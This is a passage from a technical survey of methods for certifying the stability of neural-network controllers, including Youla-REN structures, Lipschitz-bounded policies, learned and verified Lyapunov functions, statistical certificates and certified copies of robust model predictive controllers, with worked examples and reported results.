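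Their last test did allow for model error, with a pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. The error is larger at some frequencies than at others, so a single gain limit would have been too restrictive. Instead, they placed a fixed filter before the network and applied the small-gain condition to the filtered signal. Their settings imply a limit on the combined gain of filter and network of roughly 3,400 for fast signals and 0.04 for slow ones, compared with 120 at every frequency without the filter. If the network receives raw measurements instead of prediction errors, the limit for fast signals is only about 15.

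The filtered Youla-REN was stable for every pole mass tested and performed about as well as a fixed LQG controller designed for the true mass. Removing the filter worsened performance, and using raw measurements worsened it much more. A standard recurrent network added to the base controller did well for most masses but became unstable with light poles.

### Improving a plant that is already stable

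Many machines already have a controller that keeps them stable but performs poorly. Furieri and colleagues leave that controller in place and use the network only to improve performance. At each step, their method computes the disturbance that would explain the latest measurement,

ŵₜ = xₜ − f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁),

where f is the model of the plant with its existing controller. The network turns the history of ŵ into an extra action. The guarantee is that disturbances of finite energy produce states and actions of finite energy.

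With an imperfect model, the loop stays stable if

γ(M) < 1/[γ(Δ)(γ(F) + 1)],

where γ(M) is the network's gain, γ(Δ) is the gain of the model error and γ(F) is the gain of the real plant with its existing controller. For example, γ(Δ) = 0.05 and γ(F) = 3 give a limit of 5. The plant's gain appears because the model error acts on the state as well as the action. As the error shrinks to zero, the limit disappears.

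In simulation, two robots had to pass through a narrow gap to reach their targets. The existing controller brought them there but let them collide. After training, the average cost over 20 test starts was 20.94, where cost measured distance from the targets. An online optimiser designed to prevent collisions scored 25.81 and sometimes left both robots stuck at the gap. A REN of nearly the same size, without the Youla structure or a stability guarantee, scored 26.60. Its robots reached their targets and then drifted away.

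The robots also stayed stable when Furieri and colleagues stopped training early, and when the true masses were 10 per cent above or below the model's. They did not compute the gain of the model error, which they describe as cumbersome for nonlinear plants, so the mass test does not prove stability. In another test, the stable robots still crossed a forbidden line 67.49 per cent of the time. Adding a penalty to the training cost reduced this to 5.43 per cent but could not rule out crossings.

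*Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) extends the method to plants with partial measurements. It also shows how to guarantee stronger properties, such as exponential stability, if the controller can measure or reconstruct each disturbance one step later.

Pries and Ryll used the same structure on a real quadrotor. They added a REN to a standard flight controller, trained it only in simulation and flew it without further tuning. The quadrotor could follow trajectories that required more than the motors could deliver. Their proof assumes an exact model, though. To guarantee stability on a real quadrotor, the network's gain must also be limited to match the model error.

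### Limiting how sharply a policy reacts

A simpler option is to limit the sensitivity of an ordinary network without memory. A policy π has a Lipschitz bound γ if

‖π(x₁) − π(x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all states x₁ and x₂.

If a policy has a Lipschitz bound of γ, a reading error of size v changes its action by at most γv. This bound does not prove stability, since the failed policy u = −1.2x has a bound of 1.2. No policy with a bound below 1.5 can stabilise the one-variable plant from every starting state, because far from the target its action would be too weak to counter the worst disturbance.

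In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) measured the trade-off between performance and robustness on a pendulum that the controller had to swing upright. The best policy for an undisturbed pendulum switches the torque abruptly, so a small reading error can reverse the torque's direction. A policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 scored −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained network (higher is better). It kept the pendulum upright with a 0.1-second delay and with false readings chosen to do the most harm, while the unconstrained policy failed both tests. Tightening the bound to 3 hurt performance.

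They also trained networks to play the video game Pong from images. The highest possible score is 21. The table gives each network's certified bound, the highest sensitivity found by a search, the score, and the smallest average change to the image that made the policy lose.

| Network | Certified bound | Sensitivity found | Score | Smallest losing change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
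| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | never won |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

The method used to bound a network's sensitivity matters as much as the bound's value. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. The resulting bound assumes that every layer stretches the same signal as much as possible. This rarely happens, so the network ends up much less sensitive than the bound allows. Spectrally normalised networks with a bound of 20 or less never learned to win.

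Cayley layers use matrices that preserve length, which brings the true sensitivity much closer to the bound. Sandwich layers use the slope limits of the activation functions, so a single weight matrix can stretch a signal as long as the whole layer does not. With a bound of 10, the Sandwich network scored less than a point below the unconstrained one, and the image had to change at least ten times as much to make it lose.

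## Training first and proving afterwards

The methods described so far guarantee stability by restricting the network's actions, weights or architecture. A designer can also leave training almost unrestricted and look for a proof afterwards. One network learns the policy, another learns the Lyapunov function V, and a verifier then checks whether V decreases throughout a bounded region. A learned V isn't limited to the quadratic form xᵀPx, so the certified region can be much larger. But the check can fail after training, and the computation it requires rises steeply with the number of state variables.

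### Learning the policy and the Lyapunov function together

The form of the network can ensure that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. For example, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use

V(x) = xᵀPx · [1 + a·tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0))],

where ψ is a neural network and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The bracket always lies between 1 − a and 1 + a, so V is positive away from the target whatever weights ψ has.

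Training has to produce the decrease. Wei and colleagues consider plants ẋ = f(x, u) + Gw whose disturbance satisfies ‖w‖ ≤ ε(x) for a known function ε. The worst disturbance points along Gᵀ∇V, so under a policy π

V̇ ≤ H(x), with H(x) = ∇Vᵀf(x, π(x)) + ‖Gᵀ∇V‖ ε(x).

This is the same worst case as for the NLDI, except that f can be nonlinear and V need not be quadratic. The main term of the training loss is the average, over sampled states, of

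max(0, H(x) + ω(x) + margin),

where ω is a small positive function that sets the required rate of decrease. The term is zero wherever V falls fast enough, and the margin allows for states between the samples.

A small region is easier to certify than a large one, so the loss also needs terms that reward larger regions. Wei and colleagues raise V on the edge of the training box and even out its values there, so that a level set can come close to every edge and fill most of the box. Junnarkar and colleagues choose "anchor" states inside and just beyond the initial region and penalize each anchor that lies outside the current level set.

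Random samples can easily miss a thin region where V increases. Many methods therefore search for violations by projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves a state in the direction that worsens the violation and returns it to the box if it leaves. For the one-variable plant with V = x², the policy u = −2x and the motor limit |u| ≤ 1, V̇ under the worst disturbance is −x² up to |x| = 0.5 and 3x² − 2|x| beyond it. A search that starts at x = 0.6 moves outwards and finds the violations beyond |x| = 2/3, but one that starts at x = 0.4 moves towards the target and finds none. The search therefore needs many starting points.

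Counterexample-guided training puts this search in a loop:

1. Start from a linear controller and its quadratic V. Wei and colleagues report that training from random weights frequently fails on plants with many states.
2. Adjust both networks to reduce the loss on the sampled states.
3. Search for states that violate the decrease condition, and add the worst ones to the training data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds no violations for many rounds.
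5. Freeze the networks and run the verifier on a level set V ≤ c, using bisection to find the largest c that passes.

In the example, the levels 0.25 and 0.375 pass and 0.5 fails. Further bisection converges on 4/9, the level at which |x| = 2/3.

### Proving an inequality at every state

In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao used a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver as the verifier. The solver looks for a state that satisfies a logical formula, here "x is in the region and V does not decrease at x". If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. Otherwise it returns a candidate counterexample, which can be added to the training data. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) instead used mixed-integer programming, which can represent each ReLU neuron exactly with a binary variable that selects one of its two linear pieces. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024)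 used gradients to search for counterexamples and α,β-CROWN, a neural-network verifier that runs on graphics processors, for the final proof. As Wei and colleagues point out, all three methods assume an exact model and no disturbance.

α,β-CROWN bounds a network's output over a whole box of inputs. It replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound and carries these through the network. The results are usually tighter than those of interval analysis, which loses track of how quantities depend on one another. For u = −2x and x between 1 and 1.2, interval analysis places x + u between −1.4 and −0.8. Linear bounds keep the exact expression −x, which lies between −1.2 and −1.

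If the bound on a box is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the box and tries each part. This procedure is branch and bound. For the policy u = −2x without a motor limit, V falls at a rate of at least Φ(x) = x². The slope of Φ is at most 2 on [0, 1], so on an interval with midpoint m and half-width v,

Φ ≥ m² − 2v.

The bound is 0.06 on [0.5, 1], which proves the decrease there. It is −0.44 on [0, 0.5], so the verifier has to split that interval. The piece that touches the target never passes, however small it is, because Φ is zero at the target.

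Verifiers therefore leave out a small ball around the target. Shrinking the ball takes more work. Proving the decrease from x = 0.001 to x = 1 takes about 1,000 intervals with the bound above, but only eight with the bound Φ ≥ m² − 2mv − v², which also uses the slope at the midpoint.

If the disturbance does not vanish at the target, V really can increase nearby. The ball then has to cover every state where this happens, and the proof gives only ultimate boundedness, meaning that the state settles into the smallest level set of V that contains the ball. This set can be several times wider than the ball if the level sets are elongated. If the disturbance does vanish at the target, a designer can recover full convergence with a separate proof inside this set, for example using a quadratic Lyapunov function from an LMI.

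### Two-stage training without disturbances

The choice of training box is difficult. A small box limits the certified region, while in a large one few random samples fall where they are useful. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report that the region they found for a cart-pole filled less than 1 per cent of the final training box. Their method relies on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov about functions such as

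W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖² dt),

where the integral follows the motion from x for all future time. W is zero at the target, rises towards 1 at the edge of the region of attraction and equals 1 outside it. Take the one-variable plant without a disturbance, again with the motor limited to |u| ≤ 1. With a = 1, W is 0.12 at x = 0.5, 0.78 at x = 0.9 and 0.997 at x = 0.99, because states near 1 take longer and longer to return.

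In the first stage, V learns to approximate W while the policy learns to reduce V. Half of the training states come from inside the estimated region and half from places where V is close to 1. Computing W exactly would require simulating each trajectory until it converges, so Li and colleagues simulate only a short stretch and use V to estimate the rest. They periodically enlarge the training box to include every state that the returning trajectories visit.

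The second stage is counterexample-guided training. Li and colleagues tested what it adds by training cart-pole controllers with the first stage alone. Every sampled trajectory returned to the target, but a gradient search found violations of the decrease condition in every training run, and no run passed formal verification. All runs with both stages passed all three tests, while runs without the first stage failed all three.

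The final proof covers the band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. If V decreases throughout the band and no trajectory leaves the training box, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set V ≤ c₁ and stays there. When the verifier finds a counterexample near one end of the band, it narrows the band and continues. Boxes that have already passed remain valid, so the verifier does not need bisection.

Verification took less than four seconds on two-state plants with an extended version of α,β-CROWN, while the SMT solver dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours on the same problems. Verifying the four-state cart-pole took 21 hours. For a six-state quadrotor, 58 hours of verification proved only that the state never leaves one level set. The claims of convergence for the six-state plants therefore rest on a gradient search that found no violations, and those for a twelve-state quadrotor rest on a million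 simulated trajectories. Continuous-time plants are especially difficult to verify because V̇ is the product of the gradient of V and the plant's velocity, and linear bounds on products are loose.

Li and colleagues also found that two earlier continuous-time methods failed a much simpler condition, that the policy must hold the plant still at the target. In a path-following example, Chang and colleagues' code forced the steering to zero at the target, although a circular path requires constant steering. A released controller from another group applied a force of 0.37 to a resting mass that needed none. No Lyapunov proof of stability at the target can be correct for a policy that fails this condition, and evaluating the policy at that one state reveals the error.

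### An L2-gain bound for a pendulum

Unlike the earlier matrix-inequality method, the 2026 method of Junnarkar and colleagues uses quadratic constraints only for the unknown parts of the plant. The verifier analyses the sine term, the motor limit and the neurons directly.

The guarantee is a dissipation inequality on a bounded region. Let x⁺ be the state one time step after x, d the disturbance and e the output. For every x with V(x) ≤ ρ, every allowed d and every allowed response of the uncertain part, the verifier must prove

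V(x⁺) ≤ ρ and V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖².

The dissipation inequality lets V rise while a disturbance acts, so the separate condition V(x⁺) ≤ ρ is needed to keep the state from leaving the region where the proof holds. An uncertain signal w with |w| ≤ α|v| enters the check as w = αsv, where s lies between −1 and 1. The verifier can then split the range of s as it splits the range of each state variable.

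The test plant is an upright pendulum whose motor can produce 1.02 times the torque needed to hold it horizontal. In one experiment, a disturbance torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit acts on the pendulum, and the L2 gain from this torque to the pendulum's angle and velocity must stay below 100. In the other, the actual torque can differ from the commanded torque by up to 25 per cent, and the closed loop must be stable. The controller has eight ReLU neurons and two memory variables, so the closed loop has four states. The table gives the certified area in the angle-velocity plane (in rad²/s) and the total time for training and proof.

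| Proof method and training | Area, gain bound | Time (min) | Area, 25% uncertainty | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities, initial controller | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Branch and bound, initial controller | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Branch and bound, trained V | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Branch and bound, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The first two rows use the same controller and the same quadratic V, so only the proof method differs. About two thirds of the total gain in the first experiment and 70 per cent in the second therefore come from a better proof. Sector bounds let each neuron, the sine and the motor limit take their worst values independently, even though the real functions cannot.

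In the gain experiment, a gradient search on the initial design found violations just beyond the certified area of 8.2. A better proof could not have enlarged the region much with the same V and controller, so any substantial increase had to come from training. After training, the search found no violations up to an area of 13.1, slightly more than the verifier could prove.

The motor's strength explains part of the difference between the two experiments. Against the largest disturbance torque, the motor can hold the pendulum still at angles up to about 67 degrees. If it delivers only 75 per cent of the commanded torque, the limit is about 50 degrees.

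A gain of 100 is a weak requirement here, because it permits a long-run root-mean-square output of 7.5 (in combined units of radians and radians per second) under a constant disturbance of the largest allowed size. The proof that the state never leaves the region is more informative.

The certified area includes every plant state for which some setting of the controller's memory variables puts the combined state inside the region. The guaranteed area may be smaller for a controller that always starts with its memory at zero. The proof applies to a model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, not to the continuous pendulum, and it leaves out a small neighbourhood of the origin.

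### State-dependent disturbances and the cost of dimension

Wei and colleagues work in continuous time and design the networks to be faster to verify. A Lyapunov function V stays valid when multiplied by a positive constant, so limiting its slope does not, in principle, rule any out. They therefore use Lipschitz networks, including the Sandwich layers described earlier, and derive bounds on the second and third derivatives of V from the weights. Branch and bound then uses the value, slope and curvature at the centre of each box, and the derivative bounds limit the remaining error.

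The verifier checks that V is positive outside a small ball, that the level set contains the ball of radius μ where V may increase, and that V decreases in the rest of the level set under every allowed disturbance. The last check takes most of the time. The table gives its average time on a graphics processor for the smallest version of V.

| Plant | State variables | Excluded radius μ | Decrease check |
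|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 seconds |
| Third-order system | 3 | 0.5 | 1.3 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.05 | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 0.12 | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | 0.24 | 9.5 hours |

The time grows this way because halving the width of the boxes in every direction multiplies their number by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. If the only information available is that the slope is at most K, finding the minimum to within δ may require boxes about δ/K wide, and their number then grows like (K/δ)ⁿ. With a limit H on the second derivative, a width of about √(δ/H) is enough, and the number grows like (H/δ)^(n/2).

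For a box with unit sides, K = H = 1 and δ = 0.001, the theorems of Wei and colleagues give worst-case counts for two states of about 2 million boxes with the simple slope bound and 2,000 with the better bound. For eight states, the counts are 4 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10¹⁵. Real runs need far fewer boxes because most pass while they are still large. The simple slope bound was faster on the pendulum, at 0.2 seconds, but had not finished on the cart-pole after four hours. Better bounds make a few more dimensions feasible, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with dimension.

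The size of the certified region matters too. Li and colleagues needed 21 hours for a cart-pole, but their region had about 600 times the volume of the one Wei and colleagues verified in 13 seconds. The two cart-poles also had different masses and motor limits.

On the pendulum, the certified region covered 72 per cent of the state box, compared with 23 per cent for LQR and 29 per cent for the method of Chang and colleagues. On the cart-pole, it covered 5.4 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for LQR.

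The disturbances in the larger examples are very small. Wind can accelerate the quadrotor by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, which for its mass of 2 kilograms is a force of 0.006 newtons, or 0.03 per cent of its weight. Guaranteed convergence is also very slow, because the proof requires V to fall at a rate of only 10⁻⁶‖x‖. If V has to fall by 0.1 to reach the excluded ball, the proof allows this to take almost ten days, whereas in simulation the quadrotor settled in about two seconds on average.

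When the disturbance represents model error, its bound depends on the policy. Suppose the error in f is zero at the target and has a slope of at most K_x with respect to the state and K_u with respect to the action. If the policy's slope is at most γ_π, the error is at most (K_x + K_u γ_π)‖x‖. The cart-pole policy may have a slope of up to 84, so even K_u = 0.01 adds 0.84‖x‖ to the bound. A policy with a steep slope therefore needs a more accurate model of its actuators.

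### Sampling inside the proof

Sampling during training cannot invalidate the result, because the verifier checks the finished networks, but sampling can invalidate it if it decides which states the verifier checks.

Wei and colleagues set the level of V to the smallest value found at sampled points on the edge of the state box. None of the three verified conditions covers this choice. If V is lower somewhere between the samples, the level set reaches the edge of the box, and the state could leave there even though V is decreasing. If every point on the edge is within a distance h of a sample, lowering the level by h times the limit on the slope of V fixes this. For the pendulum, whose level is 1.19 and slope limit is 1, about 2,500 samples spaced 0.01 apart would require lowering the level by only 0.005. With more states, a grid on the edge would need far more samples, but branch and bound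 could check each face of the box instead.

Junnarkar and colleagues use sampling to find a tight box around each candidate level set, then enlarge it by a small margin. Any part of the level set that extends outside the enlarged box goes unchecked. The formula for V gives a box that is guaranteed to contain the whole level set. With a = 0.5, V is at least half of xᵀPx, so the set V ≤ ρ lies inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 2ρ, which extends √(2ρ(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ) from the target along the ith axis. The resulting box is usually larger than the sampled one, so the proof would take longer.

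### Statistical certificates

When branch and bound is too expensive, a designer can estimate the largest value of V̇ from samples. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, do this with extreme value theory, which describes the largest value in a big sample much as the central limit theorem describes the average. They assume a plant without disturbances and a separate proof for a small region around the target. The method has four steps:

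1. Run many searches that climb V̇ with random noise added to each step.
2. Divide the results into groups and keep only the largest value from each group.
3. Fit an extreme value distribution with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ to these maxima. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper end at μ − σ/ξ, which estimates the true maximum of V̇.
4. Resample the maxima to get an upper confidence limit for this endpoint, and accept the region if the limit is below zero and the distribution fits the data.

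On a two-state oscillator, an exact sum-of-squares proof certified 95 per cent of the true region of attraction. The statistical method accepted 83 per cent with the same V and 37 per cent with its own, simpler V. It also accepted a system with 500 states within ten minutes, while the exact methods in the comparison handled at most 20 states. However, that system was linear, and a standard matrix calculation proves stability exactly for linear systems.

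The stated confidence of 99.99 per cent holds only if the searches have explored the region long enough to reach their long-run distribution and the maximum is an isolated peak. A finite run generally cannot confirm these assumptions, so Zanotta and colleagues call the result a conditional certificate. If every search misses a narrow peak, the fitted distribution can show no sign of the error.

The extrapolation also becomes more sensitive to errors in ξ as the number of states grows. For an ordinary rounded peak, their theorem gives ξ = −2/N for N states, so the endpoint lies one scale unit σ above μ with two states and 250 units above it with 500. In the 500-state case, an estimate of ξ that is off by a factor of two moves the endpoint by 125 units or more.

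### Certificates for policies that are already trained

A designer may want a certificate for an existing policy without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning often produces a value function, which predicts the total future cost from each state and is a useful starting point for the certificate. Future costs are usually discounted, so the value function may not decrease at every step, even when the policy is stable.

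Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, add a learned correction to the value function and relax the decrease condition. V may rise temporarily as long as a weighted average over the next M steps is lower than its present value:

(1/M)[σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x₀),

where the weights σᵢ are nonnegative and average at least 1. Suppose V goes from 1 to 1.5 and then to 0.4. The ordinary condition fails at the first step, but with M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the average is 0.62 and the new condition holds.

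A linear example shows how much multi-step certificates can help. For the plant x₊ = 2x + u, where x₊ is the next state, the optimal discounted policy stabilizes the plant whenever the discount factor exceeds 1/3. A one-step certificate from matrix inequalities proves stability only above 0.81, and a two-step certificate lowers this to 0.62. Certificates over more steps come closer to the true limit of 1/3.

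Long and colleagues then trained certificates for policies that swing up a pendulum and a cart-pole, with horizons of 15 and 20 steps respectively. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole. These tests don't prove that the condition holds throughout the region. With no failures in 10,000 random states, up to 0.03 per cent of the region could still violate it, at 95 per cent confidence.

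α,β-CROWN produced formal proofs only for smaller controllers trained together with V. On a pendulum, the certified area grew from 43 with one step to 77 with two and 90 with three, but verification took longer because the verifier had to bound several future states at once. The state may temporarily leave the certified set before it converges, so the set is not a safety boundary.

Their theory assumes a plant without disturbances. With disturbances, the M-step condition would have to hold for every sequence of M disturbances, and the verifier would have to split as many as M copies of w in addition to its existing variables.

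## Imitating a robust predictive controller within an error bound

A fifth approach is to build a predictive controller that stays stable even if every action is wrong by up to some amount ε, then train a network to copy it. If the copy's actions never differ from the original's by more than ε, the original's stability proof also applies to the copy. Model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem at every time step, whereas the copy only has to evaluate a network.

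### From an error in the action to tighter constraints

In the one-variable plant, suppose a network copies the policy u = −2x with an error e of size at most ε. Then ẋ = −x + w + e, and with V = x²,

V̇ ≤ −x² + 2ε|x|.

V falls whenever |x| exceeds 2ε, so the state settles into the interval |x| ≤ 2ε. The guarantee is therefore input-to-state stability.

The copying error also reduces the push that the controller can rely on. If the motor is limited to |u| ≤ 1, the original controller must plan pushes of at most 1 − ε so that the copy stays within the limit. In the worst case, the copy then pushes with only 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, the plant returns from |x| < 0.6 under the worst disturbance, compared with |x| < 2/3 without a copying error.

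Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, extend this reasoning to nonlinear plants in discrete time. They describe the plant by two Lipschitz constants. A change in the action changes the next state by at most L_u times as much, and a change in the current state changes the next state by at most L times as much. An action error of up to ε therefore acts as a disturbance of up to L_u ε on the next state. Each later step can multiply the gap between the predicted and real states by L and add a new error, so after n steps the gap can reach

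rₙ = (1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) L_u ε = (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) · L_u ε.

With L = 1.1, this is 15.9 times the one-step error after ten steps and 164 times after thirty. If other disturbances also act on the plant, the designer adds their bound to L_u ε.

The controller plans with the undisturbed model, but it keeps the nth predicted state at least rₙ inside the state limits and every planned action at least ε inside the action limits. These margins ensure that a valid plan still exists at the next step. By then, the real state differs from the predicted one by at most L_u ε. If the controller follows the rest of the old plan from the real state, the difference is at most LⁿL_u ε after n more steps. The old plan's margin at that point is rₙ₊₁, which exceeds the rₙ required of the new plan by exactly LⁿL_u ε.

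The new plan still lacks one action at its end. A simple terminal controller supplies it if the old plan ended in a set around the target with enough room to absorb the last gap. The cost of the best plan serves as the Lyapunov function. It falls at each step by the cost of the step just taken, apart from a term that grows with the copying error.

The margins can take up much of the available space. For a simulated drone that moves only vertically, L is 1.05 and the margin reaches 9.4 on each side by the 29th step. That removes 31 per cent of the altitude range and 37 per cent of the velocity range.

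Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) avoid this growth in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* by assuming that some feedback rule would draw neighbouring trajectories together. They tighten the constraints at step n by a margin proportional to (1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a) for some a < 1, a fraction that never exceeds 1/(1 − a). For their test reactor, which needs plans 180 steps long, a = 0.9956 and the constraints shrink by 27 per cent by the end of the plan. An earlier method based on Lipschitz constants would have allowed a copying error of only 10⁻⁴¹ on the same reactor.

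### Bounding the error between training points

The training data consist of states and the actions κ(x) that the original controller chooses there. Let κ_NN be the network's policy and ε_D its largest error at any training point, and let L_MPC and L_NN be the Lipschitz constants of the two policies. Alsmeier and colleagues prove that, at a state x with a training point x* nearby,

‖κ(x) − κ_NN(x)‖ ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN)‖x − x*‖ + ε_D.

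By the triangle inequality, the left side is at most

‖κ(x) − κ(x*)‖ + ‖κ(x*) − κ_NN(x*)‖ + ‖κ_NN(x*) − κ_NN(x)‖.

The first term is at most L_MPC‖x − x*‖ and the last is at most L_NN‖x − x*‖. The middle term is at most ε_D because x* is a training point. The copying error therefore stays within ε if every state has a training point within the distance

δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

Suppose the two constants sum to 20 and ε − ε_D is 0.1. Then δ = 0.005. In the maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, each training point covers a cube with sides of 0.01. A four-dimensional unit cube therefore needs 100⁴ = 10⁸ points, and a six-dimensional one needs 10¹². In Euclidean distance, the centre of a four-dimensional grid cell lies a full grid spacing from its corners, so the spacing must be 0.005 and the four-dimensional cube needs 1.6 × 10⁹ points.

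Each point requires solving the predictive controller's optimisation problem once. At 20 milliseconds per solution, 10⁸ points take 23 days on one processor, and 10¹² take more than 600 years. A larger ε reduces the number of points but widens the margins in proportion. Less steep policies also need fewer points. In four dimensions, halving the sum of the Lipschitz constants cuts the number by a factor of 16. Training the network to match the slope of the original policy as well as its actions can make it less steep. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025), by Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, reports that on a pendulum this lowered both the largest training error and the network's Lipschitz constant.

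### A reactor with four state variables

Alsmeier and colleagues tested the full procedure on a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations. The controller sets one ingredient's concentration in the feed between 1.00 and 1.50 moles per litre and plans ten steps (five minutes) ahead. The allowed copying error is 0.05, a tenth of the action range. With L = 1.11, L_u = 0.05 and a further disturbance of up to 0.001, the margins remove about a quarter of each concentration's range by the last constrained step.

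The researchers estimated L_MPC at 3.15. To keep L_NN below 3.5, they multiplied bounds on how much each layer can stretch a signal and shrank the weights whenever the product exceeded 3.5. Reserving 0.01 for the training error gave δ = 0.0060 and a training set of 6,417,883 points. The network is small, with three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

The network's largest error on the training points was 0.0014. In 100 test runs of 160 steps each, the largest error was 0.00086, about a sixtieth of the allowed error, and neither controller violated a constraint. The average time to compute an action fell from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds. Such small errors suggest that the bound is very conservative for this plant and that much less data would have produced an equally good copy, though without the proof.

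### What the certificate depends on

The bound on L_NN follows from the weights, but L_MPC is estimated as the steepest slope that Alsmeier and colleagues found at 10,000 states, and the policy could be steeper elsewhere. The training error was well below 0.01, so the error bound of 0.05 still holds if the true constant is as high as 4.59, 45 per cent above the estimate. The plant's constants L and L_u are also numerical estimates, and the margins depend on them. The terminal set needs a separate check, but the paper gives only its size, not that of the larger set that has to absorb the last gap.

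Closely spaced training points are not enough if the original policy jumps. For example, a robot facing a pillar may go left from one position and right from another a millimetre away, so a training point on the other side of the jump gives no information about the correct action. The theorem therefore requires a nearby training point in the same region of smooth behaviour as x. These regions can have any shape, so no fixed spacing guarantees such a point, and Alsmeier and colleagues leave the spacing to be tuned for each application.

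A close fit is partial evidence that the policy has no large jumps. In the reactor, the network matches every training point to within 0.0014 and has a slope of at most 3.5, so the original controller's actions at neighbouring grid points, about 0.006 apart, can differ by at most 0.024. The policy could still jump in a narrow region between grid points without affecting the fit.

The final theorem holds "almost surely", which means with probability one. The conditions for the error bound fail on the boundaries between the regions where the policy is smooth. The theorem assumes that these boundaries have zero volume and that independent random noise with a continuous distribution acts on the plant, so the state has zero probability of landing on a boundary. A worst-case disturbance isn't random and could push the state there. The bound still holds if the policy only has a kink at the boundary,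 because two continuous policies that differ by at most ε on either side also differ by at most ε on the boundary itself. If the policy jumps there, the copy's error may exceed ε, even though the original controller tolerates every disturbance within its limits.

### Testing the copy on random trajectories

Hertneck and colleagues need no Lipschitz constant for either policy, because they check the error by sampling. They run the network from random starting states until the plant reaches the terminal set, and they compare its action with the original controller's at every step. A trajectory passes if the error never exceeds the allowed value. If a fraction m of p trajectories pass, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true probability of passing:

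m − √(ln(2/η)/(2p)), with confidence 1 − η.

In the test, 99.87 per cent of 34,980 trajectories passed. With η = 0.01, the correction is 0.87 percentage points, so with 99 per cent confidence, at least 99 per cent of random starts pass. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer.

The number of test trajectories does not depend on the number of state variables, which is an advantage over covering the state space. But the result applies only to the simulated plant, started from states drawn from the sampled distribution. Hertneck and colleagues include no disturbance other than the copying error, so a real disturbance could take the plant to states that rarely or never occur in the test.

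In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a real robot arm. The network receives eight state variables and three coordinates of the desired position. Covering an 11-dimensional cube at the spacing from the earlier calculation would take 10²² points. They used about 50 million and a less strict test that measures the error's effect on the next state. Even so, only about 90 per cent of sampled points passed. A trajectory passes only if all its points do, so they could not give a high-probability guarantee for whole trajectories. They observed no failures of the learned controller in their experiments, although it sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits, mainly because of sensor noise and a high feedback gain.

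Researchers still use statistical validation. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, replace Hoeffding's inequality with one that accounts for the observed variance. With 100,000 trajectories, this raised the guaranteed passing rate from 90.17 to 90.47 per cent. A trajectory can fail the error test and still converge. In a separate test, all 500,000 trajectories converged without violating a constraint. The allowed error was only 0.00026 on an action range of 4, so that the state would reach a small terminal set in which a linear controller takes over and brings it to the target.

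| Test system | Network inputs | Training points | Time per action, original | Time per action, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor (2018) | 2 | 1.6 million | 710 ms | 3 ms |
| Robot arm (2019) | 11 | 50 million | about 200 ms | 1 ms |
| Unstable benchmark (2026) | 2 | 6 million | 2.06 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Reactor (2026) | 4 | 6.4 million | 20.73 ms | 0.59 ms |

### Other ways to certify a fast controller

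*Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with kernel interpolation, which passes exactly through the training data and has a bound on its error between the points. The program adds points and subdivides the state space until the bound falls below ε, so it needs no separate validation. On the 2018 reactor, the program took 9 hours instead of about 500, and the resulting controller computes each action in less than 50 microseconds. The error bound depends on a norm that measures the complexity of the original policy. That norm is unknown, so this method also relies on an estimate, which the program extrapolates from the data with a heuristic.

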